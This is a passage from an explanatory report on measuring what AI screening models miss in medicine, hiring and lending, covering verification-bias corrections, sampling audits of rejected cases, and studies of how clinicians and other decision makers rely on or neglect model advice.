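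Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease found | Estimated disease among all patients in the row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of the 55 with disease, a sensitivity of 91%. The Begg and Greenes correction assumes that the disease rate among the biopsied patients in each row applies to everyone in that row. This gives an estimated 67 diseased patients among the 100 with abnormal scans (two-thirds) and 50 among the 400 with normal scans (one-eighth). The scan therefore detected 67 of about 117 diseased patients, which lowers its sensitivity to 57%. The correction also raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

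Corrections in real studies can also be large. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* reports that correction lowered sensitivity from 97% to 86% in a study of needle sampling for breast cancer. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, having a biopsy is unrelated to having the disease. Statisticians call this assumption *missing at random*, given the test result. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans for biopsy because they had worrying symptoms, those 40 were probably sicker than the other 360, and the corrected sensitivity is too low.

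The Begg–Greenes formula also needs some verified negatives. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a prostate cancer study in which 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one of them had a biopsy, because separate software had marked a lesion on his scan. The formula extends his result to the other 220. His biopsy was negative, so the formula implies that none of them had cancer, but a positive result would have implied that all 220 did. The paper repeats the usual advice to verify a randomly selected share of the people who test negative.

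That share has to be large enough to contain some misses. In the 500-patient example, finding two diseased patients instead of five among the 40 would raise the corrected sensitivity to 77%. Finding one would raise it to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers also examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One false negative among its 435 participants would have reduced the figure to 70%. The correction is least reliable for good early screens because they leave few misses to find.

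### Retraining on the cases that got through

Suppose the five removed true cases are all tumours of an unusual type that the model scores too low. The service retrains the model every year on the cases whose outcomes it knows. None of the five are in that data, so nothing in it would correct the model's low scores for such tumours. Because the service also tests the new version on passed cases, the new version may look better than the last one while missing the same tumours.

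Some training methods make this worse. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes two common ways to train hiring models on all applicants, even though only those interviewed have outcomes. One is to predict whether the recruiter would interview someone, which teaches the model to copy the recruiter. The other is to record every applicant who was not interviewed as a failure. In the screening example, this second method would add the five tumours to the training data with the label "healthy".

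*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) used a simulation modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline, where outcomes are known only for the calls that staff choose to investigate. It trained several methods on those calls and tested them on all calls. Every method that learned from outcomes did worse than it did when trained on outcomes for every call.

The first version of a model may have more useful training data than later versions. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that inconsistent human decisions help a model learn because they let through some people whom a consistent decision maker would have rejected. In Cowgill's theory, a model can remove the biases in past decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise it repeats the biases or makes them worse. If a consistent model then replaces the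 inconsistent people, the next round of training data will have less of this noise unless the service adds some deliberately.

### A silent trial before launch

The simplest time to look for a screen's misses is before it removes anything. In a silent trial, the service fixes the model and its cut-off, then scores every incoming case. People still read and decide every case as before, without seeing the scores. Once the outcomes are known, the service checks which true cases the model would have removed.

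In the running example, the person finds 85 true cases, and the model would have removed about four of them. The model's estimated sensitivity is therefore 95%, with a 95% interval from roughly 88% to 99%. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many cases. The trial also leaves out the 15 true cases the person misses, unless later follow-up finds them. If the person and the model tend to miss the same cases, the estimate is too high.

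A silent trial delays the labour savings but adds no reading and puts no patient at extra risk. In the German breast-screening study, radiologists also read the cases the model had tagged normal and found 45 cancers among them, although they could see the tags, which a silent trial would have hidden.

The miss rate measured in a silent trial applies to the model and the mix of cases at the time of the trial. A new scanner or a new source of applicants can change that rate after launch, so the service has to keep sampling the removed cases. In hiring, a silent trial at the résumé stage shows which applicants the recruiter would have shortlisted, but not which of the rejected applicants would have done well.

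### Reviewing a random sample

Let the *miss rate* be the share of removed cases that are true cases, which in the example is 5 in 5,945, or 0.08%. If the miss rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases all turn out to be clean is about (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

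This is the *rule of three*. The table applies it to the 5,945 removed cases. The sensitivity column assumes that 95 true cases got through.

| Clean reviews | Upper limit on miss rate | Hidden true cases allowed | Lowest sensitivity allowed | Share of saved readings used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 59 | 62% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 18 | 84% | 17% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 | 94% | 50% |

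Here, a miss rate below 1% is still compatible with a sensitivity of only 62%. The sample also can't distinguish a good screen from a mediocre one. A review of 300 removed cases would find no errors 77% of the time if the model had wrongly removed five cases, and more than a third of the time if it had wrongly removed 20.

Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires reviewing 3,000 cases and finding no hidden ones, which takes about half of the labour the screen was meant to save. (When the sample is half of the pile, the exact limit is slightly lower, at four hidden cases instead of six.) Even with a model this good, the review would probably find some. A sample of 3,000 would contain two or three of the five hidden cases on average, and none only about 3% of the time. Finding two would put the upper limit at about 0.2%.

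These figures assume that reviewers never miss anything. If they catch 85% of true cases, as many as about 70 cases could remain hidden after 300 clean reviews, instead of 59. If the removed cases are mostly faint ones, which the person in the earlier example catches only 45% of the time, that number rises to about 130. Reviewers also raise false alarms. At a specificity of 95%, they would flag about 15 of 300 healthy cases, and each would need a definitive test before the service could call the sample clean.

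The number of reviews needed hardly depends on how many cases the model removes, so a large service uses a smaller share of its saved readings on reviews than a small one does. A service can also pool reviews from several months, but only if the model, the cut-off and the mix of cases stay roughly the same. If 10,000 cases arrive every month, reviewing 300 removed cases a month uses 5% of the saved readings and reaches 3,000 reviews in ten months.

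### The elusion test in litigation

Lawyers already audit discarded cases in this way. In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and software often decides which documents lawyers read. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes the *elusion test*, in which lawyers read a random sample of all the documents they would otherwise neither read nor hand over. The share of the sample that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate, another name for the miss rate. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a manual for document-review software, calls it the "error rate of the discard pile".

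The test has some legal support. Consilio's *Sampling Techniques for Litigation and Investigations* (2022) quotes a 2008 ruling from a federal court in Maryland that a party choosing a search method must be prepared to explain it and show that it was suitable and properly carried out. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) has separate guidance on validating steps that exclude documents and on choosing sample sizes. An employer or hospital using an early screen could adopt the same routine, with a regulator or an internal auditor taking the place of the opponent's lawyers.

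A low elusion rate can mislead when relevant documents are rare. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can lead a team to overestimate recall, the legal term for sensitivity. In the running example, a lottery that passed 4,055 of the 10,000 cases and discarded the rest would have an elusion rate of 1%, the same as the prevalence among all arrivals, and a sensitivity of 41%. So 300 clean reviews barely show that the model is better than a lottery. ACEDS recommends sampling the reviewed documents too, so that the team can compare the number of relevant documents missed with the number found.

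Document review is easier to audit than hiring, because a lawyer can usually tell whether a document is relevant by reading it.

### Sampling more heavily near the cut-off

If the model's scores are informative, most of its misses should lie just below the cut-off. Suppose 945 of the removed cases, including four of the five true ones, scored in that range, and the other 5,000 scored much lower. A uniform random sample of 300 removed cases would include 0.25 true cases on average. Sampling 200 from the higher-scoring group and 100 from the lower-scoring group would include about 0.87, more than three times as many for the same number of cases reviewed.

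The service then has to undo the uneven sampling when it estimates the total. Each case counts in proportion to how many it stands for:

- A near-band true case counts as 945/200, or 4.7 cases.
- A far-band true case counts as 5,000/100, or 50 cases.

Without these weights, the service would treat the crowded near band as typical of the whole pile and overestimate the miss rate.

Uneven sampling is better for finding errors than for ruling them out. If all 300 reviews find no errors, the 100 from the far band only limit the miss rate there to 3%, which allows 150 hidden cases. A uniform sample of the same size would allow 59. Uneven sampling is also poor at catching the mistakes a service should worry about most, where the model confidently gives a true case a very low score. A sensible plan is to reserve part of the budget for a uniform sample and spend the rest near the cut-off. Every removed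 case should have some chance of review, because weighting cannot correct for a group that was never sampled.

### Letting a random few through

A service can instead send a random share of the removed cases to the next stage as if the model had passed them. If the share is 5%, the person reads about 297 extra cases mixed in with the 4,055. An auditor who opens a folder labelled "removed" expects to find nothing, but a person reading unmarked files doesn't know which cases the model rejected, so the rejection can't influence their judgment.

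Passing a random sample of rejected cases to the next stage is most useful where only a later stage can reveal the outcome. Some lenders approve a small random share of the applications they would normally refuse, and accept the losses in exchange for the data. Suppose a lender would normally refuse 5,000 applicants but approves 100 of them at random for $1,000 each, and 30 repay nothing. The lender loses up to $30,000 of principal, less the interest from the others, and learns that about 70% of the people it was refusing would have repaid. An employer can likewise interview a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, which mainly takes interviewers' time.

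With random passes, the service also knows exactly how likely each case was to get through, and the statistical corrections require that probability. Random passes satisfy the Begg–Greenes assumption by construction, because a random draw doesn't depend on whether a case is a true one. They also add some low-scoring cases to the retraining data.

Whether passing a case is ethical depends on the harm it could do. An extra scan reading or interview does little harm. A loan can leave someone with a debt they can't repay, and releasing defendants at random could endanger other people.

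Where random approval is unacceptable, randomising between two acceptable policies is possible instead, though it gives less information. As D'Amour explains, Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that if a lender randomly assigns applicants to one of two approval policies, the pooled outcomes narrow the possible range for an untested model's performance more than either policy's outcomes do alone. They don't determine that performance exactly, because the model might approve some people whom both policies refuse.

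### Registries and appeals

Sometimes the outcomes of removed cases become known without any review, as in cancer screening but not in hiring. A cancer registry records diagnoses wherever they are made, so a screening service can match its removed cases to the registry and count the cancers found between screening rounds. This covers all 5,945 cases and takes no reading time, but it is slow. The count also measures something slightly different from the model's errors, because it includes some cancers that were not visible on the scan and leaves out some visible ones that grow too slowly to be diagnosed within the follow-up period.

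Appeals are much weaker evidence. To appeal successfully, a person has to know a decision went against them, suspect it was wrong, think a challenge is worth the trouble, and convince a reviewer. A woman told that her scan is normal has no reason to appeal. A rejected applicant knows the result but usually can't compare their application with the ones that succeeded.

Suppose that one in ten wrongly removed people appeals, along with one in fifty of those rightly removed, and that reviewers recognise 85% of the true cases they see. The service would receive about 119 appeals and find 0.4 of the five misses on average. A year without a successful appeal would therefore be very weak evidence about the miss rate. Appeals can still expose a fault that affects many people in the same way, such as software that misreads one résumé format. The service also owes the people it removes a chance to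 appeal, whether or not their appeals help measure the miss rate.

### "Hiring as Exploration"

Li and colleagues studied whether a résumé screen could help uncover its own mistaken rejections. They used 88,666 applications submitted to a large US company between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting and data analysis. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

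They built two models to predict whether the company would hire an applicant if it interviewed them. Both started from the applications of 2016 and 2017, then selected from the later ones. The first, a standard supervised model, picks the applicants with the highest predictions. The second adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × uncertainty.

The uncertainty bonus is larger for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12% and a bonus of two percentage points, and another has 9% and a bonus of seven. The standard model ranks the first applicant higher, but the exploring model adds the bonus and ranks the second higher, with a score of 16 against 14. If the applicants it picks turn out badly, the bonus for similar applicants shrinks as data accumulate, and the model stops picking them.

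Most applicants whom the models selected had never had an interview, so Li and colleagues estimated their outcomes in three ways.

The first test compared each model with a "human score", a prediction of whom recruiters would choose, using only applicants who had been interviewed. The company hired 17% of those in the top half of the standard model's ranking but not the human score's, and 7% of those in the top half of the human score's ranking but not the standard model's. The exploring model did about as well as the standard one. But recruiters might be good at rejecting terrible applicants, and this comparison leaves those applicants out.

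The second method reweighted the interviewed applicants to represent everyone a model would have selected. If people with a certain background had a 5% chance of an interview, each one interviewed counted as 20 applicants. The method estimated a hiring rate of 32% for the standard model and 27% for the exploring model, compared with the recruiters' actual rate of 10%. It assumes that recruiters weren't using relevant information missing from the data. This assumption is more plausible here than in a courtroom because recruiters never met the applicants. However, they could see some details that the data lacked, such as the name of a university, which the data recorded only as a rank.

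The third method tested that assumption. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters were spotting hidden quality, the strict ones should have picked better people, but their interviewees were no more likely to be hired. Li and colleagues then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. The company hired about 8.5% of those with high scores from either model, against about 6% of those with low scores. These differences are in the same direction as the other results but are small enough to be due to chance.

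The two models selected very different applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people recruiters chose to interview, 4.2% of the standard model's selections and 24.3% of the exploring model's. These shares need no correction for missing outcomes, because the company recorded the characteristics of everyone who applied. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's data, its share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%.

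The evidence that exploration helps a model learn is weaker. Neither model visibly improved over the 16 months, and the exploring model's estimated hiring rate was slightly lower than the standard model's. The study used old records, so the models could learn only from selected applicants whom recruiters had also interviewed. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five of them, the model learned from only those five. In a simulation where Black applicants' chances of being hired rose steadily, the exploring model detected the change much sooner, because the standard model selected too few Black applicants to learn from.

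Hiring also reflects the company's own judgement, so neither model can discover good workers whom the company's interviewers would wrongly reject. Job-performance ratings existed for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, too few to build a model on.

All three estimates depended on people having made the original decisions, because recruiters disagreed enough that every type of applicant the models selected had some chance of an interview. The exploring model would remove that variation, because its choices are determined entirely by an applicant's characteristics and the data so far. An employer that adopted it would still need to interview a few rejected applicants at random to measure what the model was missing.

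## How people use a model's output before they decide

The calculations for the 10,000 cases assumed that the person has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity wherever the model sits in the pipeline. A late adviser can change these figures, because the person may change their answers after seeing the model's output. The pair's accuracy then depends on which disagreements the person settles in the model's favour.

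### Following the model at a fixed rate

Suppose the person follows the model in a share *f* of their disagreements, whichever of them is right. When the two agree, it makes no difference whose answer counts. So the results are the same, on average, as if the person used the model's answer on a random share *f* of all cases and their own on the rest. With the loose model, which has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, this gives

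Se = (1 − *f*) × 0.85 + *f* × 0.95 = 0.85 + 0.10*f*

Sp = (1 − *f*) × 0.95 + *f* × 0.60 = 0.95 − 0.35*f*.

As *f* rises from 0 to 1, the pair's accuracy changes linearly from the person's to the model's. At *f* = 0.5, the pair misses 10 true cases and raises about 2,228 false alarms. This holds however much the person's and the model's errors overlap.

On this line, the pair cannot beat the better of its members on either measure. To do better, the person has to follow the model more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The table shows some combinations, assuming independent errors.

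| Follows the model when it is right | Follows the model when it is wrong | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | Never | 85% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 95.6% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 5% | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Always | Always | 95% | 60% |

The person and the model disagree on 4,059 cases without the condition, and the model is right about only 297 of them. Even a person who follows the model in 80% of the disagreements where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong ends up with much lower specificity than they achieve alone. To improve both sensitivity and specificity with this model, the person has to reject nearly all of its wrong flags.

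People can make two mistakes with a model's output, and the same person can make both. They can ignore it when it is right, or accept it when their own evidence should have overruled it. The second mistake is called *automation bias*.

When the judgment is a number, researchers often measure the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance to it:

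weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees a model's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the advice has a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an average weight of about 0.3 from research on advice in general, and 0.54 from a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI. In the paper's own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated tumour-cell percentages in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a model's estimates. The model's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely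 give the same estimate twice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

### Too little weight on a good model

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays on an interface like the one they use at work. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with a model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

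The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its output reduced the average gap between their estimates and the model's by 18%, but it did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history made them slightly more accurate. A radiologist who combined their own information with the model's as well as possible would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists, so the model's output could have helped them.

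The average effect is zero because gains and losses cancel out. The output helped when the model gave a condition a very low probability, but did harm when the probability was middling. It also helped when radiologists were unsure on their own, but did harm when they had been confident that the condition was absent.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to their own reading and to the model's evidence. They worked in odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Someone who uses independent evidence correctly multiplies their own odds by the strength of the new evidence, which is the same as adding their logarithms with a weight of 1 each. The radiologists behaved as if they gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the model's evidence 0.26. If a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the model's output is eight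 times as likely with the disease as without it, the correct new estimate is 67%. The estimated weights give about 34%.

Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. But neglect alone can't explain why the advice sometimes did harm, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still does better than one who doesn't move. The radiologists also treated the model's output as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 50%, and the model then gives 30%. Taken alone, 30% is well above the usual 10%, so the radiologist counts it as a second sign of disease and, with the weights above, moves up to about 59%. But the model's estimate probably reflects the same shadow and rates it as weaker evidence of disease, which is a reason to move down. Consistent with this,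 when the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it reported higher probabilities than they did without it, while correct updating would have lowered them.

The participants varied widely, and 48% of them improved with the model's help. Underweighting also occurs when the advice isn't numerical. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in an experiment where the AI gave a qualitative recommendation.

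### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

People who, on average, give advice too little weight can still follow it when it is wrong. Several recent trials test this by planting errors in the advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Because only half of their cases had flawed recommendations, the loss on those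 cases was probably about twice as large.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a study published in July 2026, in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these images when the readers had the tool. Researchers call overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it an *omission error*. Acting on a wrong flag is a *commission error*.

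The same readers coped much better with false marks. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Each mark came with a score, and a low score may have reassured readers who were already suspicious. In one example, six of the ten readers marked a healthy mammogram as suspicious when working alone, but only two did after seeing the tool's marks, which had scores of 35% and 10%. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience with such tools. If the result holds more widely, people find a late adviser's false negatives harder to correct than its false positives, even though they see every case.

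Experience gives some protection against a model's wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also found that wrong feedback reduced accuracy more among less experienced readers, but the losses were much smaller. Accuracy fell by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

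Küper and colleagues (2025) also found smaller effects in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, in which 223 dermatologists classified 24 cases alone before seeing AI advice on each. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3% and wrong advice lowered it by 7%. By contrast, the participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting these less than the correct ones. Staff's reported trust in a model is therefore a poor measure of how often they follow it.

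The planted errors were far more frequent than a deployed system's would be, so the results are hard to apply in practice. When errors are rare, people have fewer chances to notice that the advice is unreliable, more reason to trust the system, and less practice at catching its mistakes. The trials show that trained doctors do follow wrong advice, but not how often they would do so at work.

### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

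Some evidence from real decisions comes from a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there see a model's risk score, from 1 to 20, when they decide whether to send a report of possible maltreatment for investigation. If the model predicts a high enough risk that the child will be removed from home, the system labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to reject it. For some time after the model's launch, the software fed it incorrect inputs, so some of the displayed scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

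The workers used the model but did not always follow it. The investigation rate for cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. Workers sent 66% of the cases displayed as mandatory for investigation, but only 57% of those that had the label by mistake. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Investigations of these underscored cases led the agency to open a case for the family more than half of the time, against 15% for the others in that range.

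Hotline workers could catch a faulty score more easily than radiologists can when reading a mammogram with a faulty tool. The workers had heard the call, which was not an input to the model, and they could look up the correct values of the corrupted inputs in the county's records. They had also learned the job before the model arrived, so it's not clear that new staff would do as well. A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the same model should have displayed, and most of the differences were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore show that people with separate evidence can catch a fault in a model's inputs. Radiologists looking at the same image as the model have much less to check it against.

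### Before or after a provisional answer

A common suggestion for reducing automation bias is to have people record their own answer before they see the model's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the model's output with the image. The other eight gave a provisional answer, then saw the output and could change their answer.

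When the model flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave a provisional answer first. The difference came almost entirely from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. The system displayed a flag once the model's confidence reached 60%. Among findings close to that threshold, a flag raised the chance of a report by 24 percentage points in the first group and 11 in the second, which suggests that the first group was responding to the flag itself.

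The provisional-answer group hardly ever changed their minds. They revised only 5% of the answers that conflicted with the model's. This did not save them from errors overall, because the model was more accurate than they were. On the findings where radiologists usually agree with one another, the results were:

| | Output shown with the image | Output shown after a provisional answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
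| Accuracy when the model was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 62% | 66% |

At these rates, showing the output immediately gives better accuracy if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. This model was right 94% of the time across all findings, and the group that saw its output immediately was slightly more accurate, at 91% against 90%. With so few participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The two groups took about the same time per image, even though one had a second step.

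Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, reached a more favourable conclusion about provisional answers. They asked physicians to think aloud while making diagnoses with no AI advice, with advice alongside the clinical information, or with advice after an initial diagnosis. Physicians who diagnosed first were the most accurate, and those without advice were the least accurate. Those who diagnosed first were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them. Yin and colleagues attribute this to physicians reading the clinical information more thoroughly and attending more closely to the AI's reasoning.

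*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found little overall difference between seeing a model's analysis before answering and seeing it afterwards. In the trial, 70 clinicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first, using conventional resources, scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The trial was too small to reliably detect a three-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did better by 8.9 points (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87%, so its advice was usually worth following, and the trial gives little information about what happens when the advice is poor.

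The trial also found that the clinician's answer can anchor the AI's. In a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the AI went first. Such a second opinion can reassure people without adding evidence. An easy fix is for the service to run the model before receiving the clinician's answer and withhold the output until the clinician has finished.

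AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment where it made almost no difference to errors whether radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before or after making their own reading. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they had already made a correct reading, they changed it to match the altered advice in 33.9% of cases.

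### Why a provisional answer weakens good and bad advice

A person who answers before seeing the model's output has already searched the whole case, so they cannot stop searching early because the model flagged nothing. This protects against omission errors. Writing the answer down also gives the person something specific to compare with the model's advice.

But changing a recorded answer takes effort. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on several reasons why people avoid it, including the wish to justify work already done and the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have reached. The provisional answer itself becomes an anchor. These pressures make the person less likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. If the person in the running example revised only 5% of conflicting answers, regardless of who was right, the model would add only half a true case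 and 173 false alarms per 10,000.

Requiring provisional answers is therefore worthwhile if it prevents more harm from people following wrong advice than it causes by leading them to reject right advice. It apparently did in Yin and colleagues' experiment. The physicians in that experiment had one diagnosis to reconsider and could examine the AI's reasoning, while the veterinary radiologists had 33 findings per image and saw only a probability and a flag for each. These differences may explain why the two experiments had different results, though neither experiment tested this.

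A service that records provisional answers can measure this balance once it knows the outcomes. It needs to repeat the measurement because reliance changes with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists' disagreement with an AI tool fell sharply after deployment and then levelled off.

### Showing advice in selected cases

If people can't tell good advice from bad, a system can be designed to show them only the advice that is likely to be good. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, ran an online experiment in which 1,096 participants each estimated the risk that 50 criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Participants gave their own estimate first. In one group, a second model then predicted whether the risk algorithm would be more accurate than the participant on that case, and displayed the algorithm's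 estimate only if so. This second model was trained on 6,250 estimates that people had made in an earlier experiment.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Share who adopted it exactly | Accuracy score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | no advice | 0.719 |
| At random times | 68.3% | 0.755 |
| Always | 30.5% | 0.770 |
| When the second model chose to show it | 73.5% | 0.781 |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 72.3% | 0.825 |

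The score is one minus the squared error, so a perfect prediction scores 1. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

People responded much more strongly to advice they saw less often, which Noti and Chen call a *scarcity effect*. Participants in the random group adopted the advice more than twice as often as people who always saw it, but their estimates were less accurate. The second model did better because it mostly withheld the advice when the participant was already closer to the truth. It showed the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases, and its choice to show or withhold was right 74% of the time.

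Constant advice also changed how people judged cases before they saw the algorithm's estimate. Without advice, participants gave about a tenth of defendants a risk of zero, and these estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting it. Those who saw advice only on selected cases continued to predict zero. In a pipeline, a person who has learned to imitate the model is a weaker check on it because they make more of the same errors.

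The gain in accuracy came with fewer false alarms but more misses. When Noti and Chen divided defendants into high and low risk, participants with selected advice wrongly rated 23% of the low-risk defendants as high-risk, compared with 38% for participants who always saw advice. But they missed 51% of the high-risk defendants, compared with 42%. A service where misses do most of the harm could reasonably choose to always show advice, or train the selection rule to give misses more weight. The participants were members of the public without professional experience of such decisions, and specialists may respond differently.

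Selective advice works best after the person has given a provisional answer. The system uses that answer to decide whether to give advice, and the person has finished looking by the time it stays silent. If a radiologist saw flags on only some images from the start, the lack of a flag could make them less attentive to the others, as seems to have happened in the eye-tracking study.

Another option is to show all the advice and indicate how reliable each piece is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light-coloured rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points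 higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two signals together, so it can't separate their effects. The case ratings would be much less useful for catching mistakes that all the language models tend to make.

In the experiment with altered mammogram advice, radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when they had heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI, AuntMinnieEurope reports. When the advice came first, the rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8%. However, every radiologist used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

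### Asking for reasons when people agree

Organisations that worry about people ignoring a model often require a justification for each override. Similarly, a worker at the Allegheny hotline could accept a mandatory label alone but needed a supervisor to reject one. Such rules add work to each disagreement, whether the model is right or wrong. In the running example, the model wrongly flags 3,762 cases that the person would correctly turn away. If each rejection required two minutes of writing, rejecting all of these would take the person about 125 hours, while accepting every flag would require no writing.

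A more balanced rule is to require a short reason whether people agree or disagree with the model, based on the case rather than the model's score. A radiologist who agrees with a flag would note the size and position of the mass, and one who disagrees would note why the marked area looks benign. Someone who has simply accepted the flag will find this difficult because they have no evidence of their own to record. Agreeing with a "normal" result is harder to justify because there is nothing to point to, but the radiologist can record which areas they checked.

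The evidence for this rule is indirect, because none of the trials described above tested compulsory reasons for agreement. The rule fits Yin and colleagues' finding that people judged advice better when they engaged with the reasoning. Fogliato and colleagues also cite experiments with *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can use the advice, for example by having them wait for it. These measures reduced reliance on AI and improved performance, but took more time. A service with thousands of agreements a week could save time by asking for reasons on only a random sample, chosen after the person has answered.

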